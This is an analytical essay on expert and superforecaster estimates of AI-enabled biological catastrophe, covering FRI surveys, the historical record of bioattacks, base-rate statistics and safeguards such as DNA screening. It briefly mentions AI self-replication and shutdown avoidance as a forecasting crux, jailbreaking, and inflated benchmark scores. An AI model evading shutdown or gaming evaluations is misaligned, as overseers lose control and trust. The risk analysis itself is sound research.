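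The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Knowledge of biology cannot explain this pattern, because knowing more about viruses is no reason to expect a nuclear war. The pattern could come from participants' general sense of how fragile civilisation is, or from their habits in writing down small probabilities. It could also come from recruitment, since the effective altruism movement is concerned with all three dangers.

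The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found no correlation between participants' beliefs about existential risk and their accuracy on the tournament questions that had come due, so the more worried participants were not simply worse at forecasting. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower risk estimates for every source, but FRI is still testing whether that skill indicates reliable forecasts about the distant future.

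### The 2023 collaboration on AI risk

FRI examined the role of outlook more closely in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. It ran in April and May 2023 and dealt with existential catastrophe from AI, not biology. FRI published the results in 2024, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the collaboration's design in detail.

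The 22 participants were 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had stood out for the quality of their reasoning. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. FRI found them by starting from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that lasted at least a million years, with a population below one million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

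Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, debated online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table gives each group's median, except in the row for the range.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
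| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range of final forecasts | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several severe outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

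At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower probability than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement. Differing expectations about the near future also explained little of it. FRI asked participants to find "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the typical pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap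 from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%.

Participants disagreed much more about the long run. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI. These are questions of fact, but nobody can settle them soon, so people have to answer them from more general beliefs. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. They wanted demonstrations of dangerous abilities and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, to which the concerned group gave more weight.

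Both groups reasoned from past cases, but they chose different reference classes, much as the teams in 2022 had disagreed about which biological attacks to count. The concerned participants argued that the arrival of a more intelligent species often drives less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. One of them lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared.

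### How far the AI result applies to biology

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) chose these participants because they disagreed strongly, so their failure to converge doesn't show how a more typical group would behave. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* left open whether a similar project on another subject would produce similar results, and whether the difference in trust in theoretical arguments would appear in other debates.

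The disagreement about AI also differed in that it was already large at a threshold short of extinction. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity was 32 times the sceptics'. On engineered pathogens in 2022, the experts' probability that at least 10% of humanity would die was less than four times the superforecasters', and most of the gap appeared between that threshold and extinction.

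The 2022 forecasts for AI allow a more direct comparison. Rosenberg and colleagues reported that the median forecast for an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100 was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. The medians for extinction from AI were 3% and 0.38%. Dividing the second pair of medians by the first suggests that AI experts saw roughly a 25% chance that such a catastrophe would end in extinction, and superforecasters roughly 18%.

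| Cause of the catastrophe | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 18% |
| Engineered pathogen | 33% | 1.25% |

The superforecasters' estimate of the risk from AI was close to the AI experts' estimate, and the two groups differed greatly only on pathogens, where the superforecasters gave a low figure. A general belief that some people always survive should have lowered their figure for AI too, so a specific belief about how pandemics end explains the estimates better. They may have thought that a pathogen would fail to reach isolated communities, whereas an AI system could seek out survivors, but nobody recorded their reasons.

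GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers another sign that the gap between experts and superforecasters is not fixed. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed its step-by-step estimate of deaths from epidemics caused by lone attackers, and the two groups' medians were similar, though very uncertain. These reviewers had all considered the same route to disaster, while the people who forecast extinction in 2022 had each been free to imagine their own.

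## What the record of biological attacks can and cannot show

The forecasters who disagreed in 2022 about which attacks to count had few to choose from. According to *Bioterrorism*, a historical review by the Counter Extremism Project, deliberate releases of pathogens and toxins have killed several tens of thousands of people, most of them killed by Japan during the Second World War. All these releases combined killed fewer people than the 100,000 in FRI's 2025 survey question. No individual or group acting without a government has come close to killing that many.

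### A century of cases

*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998; later revised to cover cases to the end of 2000) collects every public allegation Carus could find that someone had covertly used, acquired, threatened to use or taken an interest in a biological agent. Of the 269 allegations, 20 were about governments. Carus confirmed 180 of the other 249, and 137 of those 180 were only threats or hoaxes. Terrorists were responsible for 27 of the 180 confirmed cases, and criminals or unidentified people for the rest.

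| Confirmed terrorist cases, 1900–2000 | Number |
|---|---|
| All cases, including threats and hoaxes | 27 |
| The group acquired an agent | 8 |
| It used the agent or tried to | 5 |
| People verifiably fell ill | 1 |
| People verifiably died | 0 |

The one attack in the count known to have made people ill took place in Oregon in 1984. Members of a religious cult, the Rajneeshees, contaminated food in restaurants, and 751 people fell ill, about 45 of whom went to hospital. The cult wanted to keep residents from voting in a local election, so the most effective attack in the count was not an attempt at mass murder.

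Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists, spent an estimated $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. It tried to spread two biological agents, but Carus found no evidence that it had produced any pathogen or toxin. Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, used sarin, a chemical nerve agent, and killed at least 12 people.

In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, in what the publication Transformer described as the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. The main suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher, so he already had skills that most attackers lack. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there had been fewer than "a couple dozen" biological attacks in history.

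The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's training course *biological warfare and bioterrorism* draws the common conclusion from this history that a crude, small attack is likely, while the risk of a sophisticated one with mass deaths is low. But "low" could mean 1% a year or 0.01%, and forecasters have to choose between such figures.

### Estimating a rate from zero events

No biological attack has caused mass death since 1945, so the observed base rate is zero, but an event can be possible and still not happen in 80 years. To estimate the rate, statisticians start with a prior, a judgment about which rates are plausible, made before looking at the record, and then adjust it using the record.

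Laplace's rule treats every yearly probability from 0% to 100% as equally plausible at the start. If an attack occurred in s of n years, the estimated chance for the next year is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no attack in 80 years, the rule gives 1/82, or about 1.2% a year. It works as though the record had two extra years, one with an attack and one without. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting point, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. It works as though the record had one extra year with half an attack in it, which gives 0.5/81, or about 0.6% a year, about half the first estimate from the same history.

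A third method is to find the rates that would make the record unlikely. If the yearly probability of an attack is p, the chance of 80 years without one is (1 − p)⁸⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3.7%, which gives an upper bound at the usual 95% confidence level. Any lower rate, including one very close to zero, is reasonably compatible with the record.

Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior both give a higher figure than the median expert's 0.3% baseline in 2025, even though that baseline includes accidents as well as attacks. This doesn't show that the experts were complacent, because Laplace's rule starts by treating a yearly risk above 50% as just as plausible as one below it, which is an implausible assumption for attacks of this kind. Someone with good reasons to think such attacks are difficult should start with lower rates and will end with a lower estimate.

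### How far the record separates two forecasts

The record can also help to choose between two rates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert's estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities. We cannot test the second forecast against past decades, because that kind of AI did not exist for most of them, but the two figures are useful examples of a low and a high rate.

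The chance of 80 years without a catastrophe would be 0.79 if the annual risk had been 0.3% since 1945, and 0.30 if it had been 1.5%. The record is therefore about 2.6 times as likely under the lower rate. Someone who had considered the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 72%. Someone who had considered the higher rate four times as likely should still give it a probability of about 60%. It would take nearly 250 years without a catastrophe for the record to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

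A single qualifying event would reverse the result. GovAI's report on bioterrorism cites research that attributes the 1977 influenza pandemic to a failed vaccine trial or a laboratory accident. The 2025 survey question includes accidents, so if that pandemic killed more than 100,000 people, the 80 years contain one qualifying event. The chance of exactly one event is 0.19 at a rate of 0.3% a year and 0.36 at 1.5%, which favours the higher rate by about 1.9 to 1. The record of zero covers only deliberate attacks, so anyone who uses it to judge a forecast of all human-caused epidemics has to decide whether to count the 1977 pandemic.

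These calculations also assume that the risk was the same in 1950 as in 2020. Some experts interviewed for the GovAI report said that Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, a former professor who sent mail bombs, might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible to them. If only the last 25 years resemble the present, the quiet years favour the lower rate by only about 1.35 to 1.

The history of attacks is even less informative about extinction, where the gap between the groups was widest. If the 2022 medians for engineered pathogens are converted to yearly rates, 80 years without extinction are only 1.01 times as likely under the superforecasters' rate as under the experts'. Even this small difference is doubtful evidence, because nobody would have survived to record an extinction.

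### Four estimates of how often people try

Attempts are more common than successes, so counting them provides more data. In his report for GovAI, Luca Righetti estimated how many people per million would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a pathogen that could cause an epidemic. He considered only individuals and groups of up to five, and compared four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Attempts per million people a year | How Righetti used it |
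|---|---|---|
| Past pursuit of unconventional weapons | About 0.01 | Estimate for science and engineering graduates |
| Other violence, such as plots against US presidents | About 0.1 | Rough comparison |
| Extremist beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
| Survey of experts and superforecasters | 0.01 to 100 for graduates; 1 to 100 for people with laboratory biology doctorates | Upper bound |

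For the first estimate, Righetti used a database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It listed 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which people pursued biological agents other than toxins. At least half of those whose education he could learn had a degree. That suggests six or seven cases among some 21 million graduates over about 30 years, or roughly one per 100 million graduates a year. Few of these people would have chosen a contagious agent, but the database probably missed other cases, and he judged that the two errors roughly cancelled out. A colleague who reviewed case histories found about 2.5 comparable cases since 1970, or one per 450 million graduates a year.

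The second estimate appears to contain an error. The report's main text divides 32 plots to assassinate US presidents by 400 million person-years (one person-year is one person observed for one year) and gets about 0.1 per million. An appendix uses the same 32 plots but gets one per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix is correct, because about 175 million adults over nearly 80 years is about 14 billion person-years. The higher figure also conflicts with Righetti's other comparisons. He estimated US mass shootings at one per 12 million adults a year, or about 0.08 per million, and judged that attempts to cause an epidemic were probably more than ten times rarer.

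For the third estimate, Righetti considered apocalyptic belief, hatred of humanity and radical environmentalism. He guessed from the sizes of online communities that about 450,000 people in the United States might hold a belief whose extreme form could justify causing an epidemic. He then estimated what share held the extreme form, what share of those acted on it in a year, and what share of those acts would involve a pathogen. He looked at data on jihadist terrorism, far-right killings and environmental civil disobedience to judge how often extremists act. The median result was one attempt every ten years among all US adults, or about 0.0005 per million. He treated this result as a lower bound because it covered only three ideologies and because some attackers have no coherent ideology.

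The fourth estimate came from the 2025 survey, in which 46 experts and 22 superforecasters forecast what proportion of people in each of several groups would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create a weapon that could start an epidemic, intending to kill more than 10,000 people. Both experts and superforecasters gave rates far above the historical ones. The highest rate, 100 per million, would mean 2,000 attempts a year among the world's roughly 20 million science and engineering graduates, whereas Carus confirmed 27 terrorist cases of any kind in a century. The central answers were lower, at about one in 10 million for people without specialist training and one in 100,000 for specialists, which implies a few attempts a year in total.

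Righetti thought some participants had misunderstood the question. The format may also have misled them, because 0.01% looks like a tiny share of graduates but equals 100 per million. Either way, superforecasters would have given much lower attempt rates if they had only extrapolated from the history of terrorism.

With the second estimate corrected, the three historical approaches suggest an attempt rate of about 0.01 per million or less. The appendix gives an overall best guess of 0.001 per million, with a range from 0.0002 to 0.02. But in his final risk estimate, Righetti used 0.03 for graduates and 0.3 for people with laboratory biology doctorates. There is a case for a higher rate among specialists, who are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed, but even the graduate rate is 30 times the appendix's best guess. The estimated risk is proportional to the attempt rate.

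### What the public record misses

Public records miss some plots because police don't publicise every case and some people give up before anyone notices. US law does not require state and local authorities to report every ideologically motivated crime they prevent. The undercount may be large for ricin, a poison that does not spread from person to person. Public sources list about eight US incidents this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists Righetti consulted for GovAI's report felt strongly that more than ten people a year intended to use it. If they are right, the true number is more than 30 times the public count. However, they offered no data that outsiders can check, and the undercount may be different for contagious agents.

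A count of cases can depend heavily on how much research goes into it. Carus had once identified only 12 terrorist cases, but by the 2001 revision he had 27. Some were new, and others came from further work on older incidents. Secrecy also makes attacks hard to count, because many succeed only if people mistake the outbreak for a natural one. The first official account of the 1984 attack in Oregon did not appear until 1997.

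Under-reporting affects the count of attempts much more than the count of mass-death attacks. A failed plot can stay secret, but people would notice an epidemic that killed 100,000, although investigators might never establish that someone had started it. Unrecorded failures also affect the estimated risk less than they first appear to.

Suppose ten groups tried to cause an epidemic over 80 years and all failed. Laplace's rule, applied to attempts instead of years, gives the next attempt a 1 in 12 chance of success. At one attempt every eight years, the risk is about 1% a year. Now suppose 290 more groups had tried in secret and also failed. The chance of success falls to 1 in 302, but there are almost four attempts a year, so the risk is about 1.2% a year. The hidden attempts barely change the annual risk because they raise the estimated rate of attempts and lower the estimated chance of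 success by a similar factor.

Secret plots could matter much more in the future. If a new tool gave every attempt a 10% chance of success, ten attempts in 80 years would lead to one successful attack on average, while 300 attempts over the same period would lead to one about every three years. If the tool only doubled each attempt's previous chance of success, the risk would double in both cases. How much secret plots matter therefore depends on whether new technology would remove the obstacle that stopped them or only make it somewhat easier to overcome.

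Attempts also cluster in time. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and individuals without links to any group carried out about half of them. After Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack, US investigations into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials rose from about a dozen a year to 74 in 1997 and 181 in 1998, according to *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (1999). Nineteen of Carus's 27 terrorist cases date from the 1990s. Part of that increase reflects attention and imitation rather than capability, since most of the cases he confirmed overall were threats or hoaxes.

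A long-run average overstates the risk in quiet periods and understates it during waves. Waves also make the earlier calculations less reliable, because those calculations treated each year as independent. If attempts depend on a few movements that last for a decade or more, 80 quiet years may amount to only a handful of independent observations. A prominent biological event does not always start a wave. GovAI's report cites research suggesting that COVID-19 did not make the Islamic State or al-Qaeda noticeably more interested in biological weapons. Lone attackers may respond differently.

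### Few attempts or many failures

There have been no mass-death attacks, either because almost nobody wants to carry one out or because the few who want to cannot. The two possible explanations have different implications for AI.

The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, as Transformer noted, yet biological attacks have stayed extremely rare. This suggests that attacks are limited mainly by motive. Terrorists also have reason to avoid contagious agents, which could kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. Many terrorists want publicity for a cause and can get it more easily with bombs or guns.

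There is also good evidence that a lack of ability has limited biological attacks. Carus found people who wanted to cause mass casualties and concluded that they lacked the means. A historical study by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, found that incidents became more frequent over the 20th century but that both states and non-state groups struggled with at least one necessary technical step. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed even though the group had the motive, money and trained staff.

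Both explanations are probably partly right, but the record cannot show how much each contributes. The number of mass-death attacks would be the same whether ten attempts had failed or none had been made, and public sources are least reliable on the failed attempts that would help distinguish the two explanations. Batalis similarly told Transformer that with so few cases, it is hard to tell whether the barrier is knowledge or something else.

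If a language model gives knowledge to people who already want to kill, a larger share of attempts could succeed even if the number of attempts stays the same. Amodei's warning about malicious people of average ability requires only that higher success rate. A count of past attacks is a poor guide to whether the rate will rise, because those people had no such help in the period the record covers.

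However, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the likelihood of an attack could stay low even if AI made information easier to obtain, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They reviewed models from 2024 and earlier, but their point about these other requirements does not depend on how good the models were. Forecasters seem to have made a similar allowance in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* They predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold increase in novices' laboratory success, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

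AI would change both the number of attempts and how often they succeed if people decided whether to try partly by judging their chances. Righetti compared someone who expects a project to take a year and have a 1% chance of success with someone who expects three months and 20%. The second person is more likely to begin. This decision depends on what people believe about AI, so publicity that exaggerated its usefulness could increase attempts without improving anyone's chances. An improvement that nobody noticed would make attempts more likely to succeed but no more common. Greater ability could also strengthen motive, because a successful attack could inspire imitators.

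The two effects multiply. In Righetti's model, raising only graduates' laboratory success rate to about 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their attempt rate to one per million leaves expected deaths below 33,000. Doing both brings the figure above 100,000. For his main AI scenario, he assumed, based on his own judgment, that graduates' attempt rate would only double, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million, when AI made success much more likely. The first sign of a real increase in attempts would probably be more failed and abandoned plots, which are the events public records are most likely to miss.

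## The 2025 survey: how AI capabilities would change the forecasts

The record of past attacks cannot show how much language models would change the risk, so the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed forecasters on that question in 2025. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the survey as the largest study to date of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons.

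### Who took part and what FRI asked

FRI recruited 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. According to TIME, it surveyed them between December 2024 and February 2025. The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and eight in laboratory biology alone. More than three-quarters of the experts had a doctorate. FRI invited the superforecasters because of their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

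The 2025 expert group was larger than the 2022 group of 14 biorisk experts and probably more senior, since Williams counted eight graduate students among those 14. But it was not a random sample of the field either, because someone who attends a workshop on AI and biosecurity probably already thinks the subject deserves attention.

Two of the survey's thirteen authors also worked on closely related research. Luca Righetti used some of the survey's answers in his GovAI report, so the survey and the report are not independent sources. Seth Donoughe works at SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, and was testing AI systems on one of the abilities in the survey while participants were still responding.

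Participants first gave the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave it again under thirteen scenarios, each supposing that AI had shown a particular ability. In one, AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test. In others, it enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to complete a defined virology task in the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute set these evaluations in the first quarter of 2026, about two years before the start of 2028. The interval matters because people would need time to decide to use an ability and then try to cause harm with it.

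### The two groups' forecasts

| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% | 1 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 5 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete a defined virology task | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% | 1.3 |

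A yearly risk of 0.3% corresponds to one such epidemic about every 330 years, and 1.5% to one every 67 years. If each epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the rise in risk would add 1,200 expected deaths a year. The real expected toll would be higher, perhaps much higher, because the forecasts cover every epidemic above the threshold, including one that killed 50 million. Two forecasters could therefore both answer 0.3% while expecting very different death tolls.

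FRI's summary gives exact medians only for the experts, but FRI described the superforecasters' results as similar, which suggests a much smaller gap than the hundredfold one on extinction in 2022. FRI also reported that both groups expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially.

Individuals may have disagreed even though the medians were similar. The 95% confidence interval around each expert median in FRI's chart indicates how far the median might move if FRI drew another sample of the same kind. With enough people, that interval can be narrow even when their answers are far apart. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later FRI panel whose median was also 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

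### Why the gap of 2022 did not reappear

Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts in the 2025 survey, probably because FRI asked a question on which they had never differed by much, rather than because they had settled their differences.

The number of deaths in the question explains most of the change. In 2022 the groups disagreed mainly about whether a disaster that had killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone, and a question about 100,000 deaths doesn't depend on that. At the 100,000 threshold, the superforecasters gave the higher forecast in 2022, about 0.19 attacks by 2050, or nearly 0.7% a year, while the median expert expected none. If their 2025 baseline was close to the experts' 0.3%, it was less than half the rate their 2022 forecast implied for attacks alone. Their agreement with the experts in 2025 therefore doesn't show that they had become more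 worried.

The nearer date probably mattered less than one might expect. Forecasters could disagree less about 2028 than about 2080, because less can change in three years. But in 2022, the experts' forecast for engineered pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity was 4.9 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and only 2.6 times for 2100.

Accidents may explain why the two groups' totals were similar. FRI explicitly told its later panel that "human-caused" covers accidental releases as well as deliberate ones. In 2022 the two groups nearly agreed on laboratory escapes that kill more than 1,000 people, with medians of 0.5 and 0.68 by 2050, or roughly 1.8% and 2.4% a year. If, purely for illustration, one in ten of those escapes killed more than 100,000, accidents alone would contribute about 0.2% a year on either group's forecast. That is two-thirds of the 0.3% baseline, and even a large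 disagreement about attacks would barely affect the totals. Experts still hotly debate how large the risk from laboratory accidents is, according to Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026).

The share of accidents also affects how large an increase in attacks the AI forecasts imply. If accidents make up 0.2 percentage points of the 0.3% baseline and AI leaves them unchanged, successful attacks would have to rise from 0.1 to 1.3 points for the total to reach 1.5%. That is a thirteenfold increase in successful attacks, compared with a fivefold increase in epidemics overall. But if AI led many more beginners to work with viruses, accidents could rise too, and the increase in attacks would be smaller.

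The 2025 survey also sampled different experts, which probably affected the results. In Clancy's conversion of the 2022 medians into yearly rates, the experts gave a 0.18% annual risk until 2030 that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. In 2025 the median expert gave 0.3% for any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Someone who held both views would have to believe that 60% of these epidemics would kill about 80 million people, which hardly anyone would defend, since many would be accidents with ordinary pathogens. The 2025 experts were evidently less worried than those of 2022. Because language models had improved a great deal in between, the choice of different people is a likelier reason than a change of mind. For the superforecasters, whose 2022 figure was 0.04%, the corresponding share is about 13%, if their 2025 baseline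 was also near 0.3%.

### What a conditional forecast means

Assuming that AI has matched the virologists can raise a forecaster's estimate for two reasons.

One view is that the ability itself makes an attack easier. Donoughe told TIME that safety experts have long seen troubleshooting, or finding out why an experiment failed, as an important obstacle for terrorist groups. With AI, he said, the necessary expertise "could become accessible to many, many more people". On this view, the test measures a skill that attackers lack.

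The other is that a good result on one test is evidence of broader abilities. If a model is better than virologists at diagnosing failed experiments, it is probably also good at planning, explaining things to beginners and using other software. A forecaster might raise the estimate because of those abilities, and would have raised it just as much if the model had done well on an equally difficult test in a different subject.

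Some researchers deliberately ask for this broader inference. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a Delphi study, in which experts revise their estimates after discussing one another's reasons. The organisers told the experts the difficulty of a set of tasks that a model could solve and encouraged them to infer what else such a model could do. They also brought in superforecasters to question the experts' reasoning. They chose this approach because they thought the connection between abilities and risk was too complex for a direct formula.

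The arithmetic of conditional forecasts is the same under both interpretations. A consistent forecaster's baseline is an average over the futures in which AI achieves the result and those in which it doesn't:

baseline risk = (chance of the result × risk with it) + (chance of no result × risk without it)

Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI will match the virologists by early 2026, and puts the risk at 1.5% if it does. That possibility accounts for 0.15 percentage points of the 0.3% baseline. The other 0.15 points come from the 90% chance that AI doesn't match them, so the risk if it doesn't is about 0.17%. The baseline already includes the forecaster's expectations about AI, so it is not an estimate of the risk without AI.

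The calculation does not assume that the ability to pass the test would cause any epidemics. For example, AI might develop quickly in one future in ten and pass the test only in those futures, where the risk is 1.5% for many different reasons. The forecaster would still answer 1.5%, but a company that stopped its model from answering virology questions would remove little of the danger.

The formula also limits the probability that a forecaster can give the result without contradiction. If the baseline is 0.3% and the conditional estimate is 1.5%, that probability can be at most 20%, because a higher one would push the average above 0.3% even if the risk in all other futures were zero. Group medians need not obey the formula exactly, but most participants did consider an early result unlikely.

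The survey's other answers suggest that many forecasters treated the scenarios partly as signs of general progress. The median expert gave a slightly lower risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a laboratory task (1.25%) than if it did well on a written test (1.5%). Practical success by untrained people is much closer to what worries biosecurity specialists, so participants who considered only the ability named in each scenario should have given that scenario the higher figure. Several of the other abilities also raised the estimate by a similar amount. However, the difference between the two figures is small enough to be noise in a group of 46, and some participants may have written a figure near 1% whenever a scenario sounded serious. Either way, the survey is better evidence that forecasters expected stronger AI to raise the risk than of which ability would raise it most.

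### What safeguards would change

FRI then asked participants how much two kinds of protective measures would reduce the risk, assuming AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to complete the laboratory task.

One kind of safeguard applied to the AI models. Companies would protect them against jailbreaking, the use of cleverly worded requests to get answers a model should refuse. Frontier models would also have to be proprietary, so that outsiders could not download the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and remove the protections. The other kind applied to companies that make synthetic DNA and related molecules to order. Major economies would require them to check their customers and screen orders for suspicious requests. When TIME covered the survey, the law did not require these companies to screen the sequences they received.

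With both kinds of measure in place, the median expert's estimate in the 50% scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing nearly nine-tenths of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. The two together also brought the estimated risk close to the baseline in the 10% scenario.

Forecasters seem to have had a particular route in mind, in which an untrained person gets help from a model and buys materials from a company, and to have thought that controls on chatbots and DNA orders would block it. The result is some evidence for this, because the controls should not have reassured forecasters so much if they had seen the scenarios only as signs of general progress that makes the world more dangerous.

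Even with the safeguards, however, AI would probably add more risk than the 0.1-point difference between 0.4% and the 0.3% baseline. The baseline reflects whatever protections participants expected to exist in 2028. The risk added by AI should instead be measured by comparing 0.4% with the risk under the same safeguards but without the AI ability. That risk would probably be below 0.3%, because screening would also stop some attackers who did not use AI.

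The forecasts also assume that governments and companies adopt the measures and that the measures work, so the 0.4% is not a forecast of what current policy will achieve. A requirement to keep frontier models proprietary would not affect open models that people had already downloaded, and screening in the major economies would not cover suppliers elsewhere. Participants could allow for such gaps, and some of the remaining 0.4% may come from them.

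### What the virology test measures

The test in the 1.5% scenario is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of problems in troubleshooting virology experiments. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working in a laboratory and often can't fully put into words. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, considers the VCT more informative than other biological tests because it targets this kind of knowledge. A model could do well on a test of textbook facts and still be little help to someone trying to work out why an experiment failed.

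Whether AI "beats the experts" depends on which experts it is compared with. The same post notes that OpenAI's models outperformed the median expert on some of OpenAI's own biological evaluations but struggled to reach the experts' consensus score. FRI chose a demanding standard for its survey, the best of five teams of virologists. When OpenAI's o3 matched that standard in April 2025, weak human competition could not explain the result, although five teams are a small sample.

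A model can score high on a test for reasons other than the skill the test is meant to measure. Anthropic found that its models' scores on some computational biology tasks were inflated because the models used knowledge they already had, when the tasks were meant to test reasoning and tool use. These tasks were not part of the VCT, but the finding is a reason to be careful when interpreting any single score.

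Test scores may also understate what a model can contribute. Zhang and Knight (2026) pointed out that most evaluations give a model one attempt at each question, whereas a person could, in theory, talk to several models for hours, ask about problems as they arose and refine a plan. But a beginner might get less help from a model than its test scores suggest, because test questions describe the problem clearly, while a beginner may not know which details matter or notice a wrong answer.

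The most serious limitation is that a written test leaves out the materials, equipment and practical skill that an attack also requires. Peppin and colleagues, who wrote before o3's result, argued that judging AI's biological risk with confidence requires a sound account of how AI would lead to harm and a robust way to test it. They found that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. The VCT partly meets the second requirement because it compares models directly with specialists on practical problems. But it doesn't show whether a lack of troubleshooting skill is what has stopped attackers, and the rise in the forecast from 0.3% to 1.5% depends heavily on that.

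### The missed dates

FRI also asked when AI would reach these abilities, and both groups were badly wrong. The median respondent did not expect AI to match the top team on the VCT until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025, two months after the survey closed. Most experts expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. FRI thought it likely that AI had also reached a second ability, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

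Part of the error may have come from overestimating the virologists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the team ran the study comparing models with virologists after seeing how much the VCT result affected the risk forecasts. Participants therefore had to guess both how well the best human team would do and how fast AI would improve. Anyone who greatly overestimated the virologists would have set the date too late even with a perfect forecast of AI's progress. Still, a forecast of after 2030 for something that happened within months is a large error, and both the domain experts and the superforecasters made it, despite the superforecasters' skill in short-range geopolitical forecasting.

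The condition attached to the 1.5% forecast has thus been met, earlier than the participants had expected. TIME's headline was "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". If the participants meant what they said and have learned nothing else since, they should now put the risk for 2028 at about 1.5%.

But when they answered, most of them did not expect a model to match the virologists until the next decade, and they may have pictured a far more capable system than o3. Anyone who had raised their estimate because of abilities that o3 turned out to lack would have good reason to reverse some of the increase. The later panel's forecast fits this interpretation. FRI surveyed that panel some months after the o3 result, and its median was 0.3%, even though its question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panel was made up of different people,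 some of whom may not have known about the VCT result, so the comparison cannot show that anyone changed their mind. It does suggest that a fivefold increase had not become the common view.

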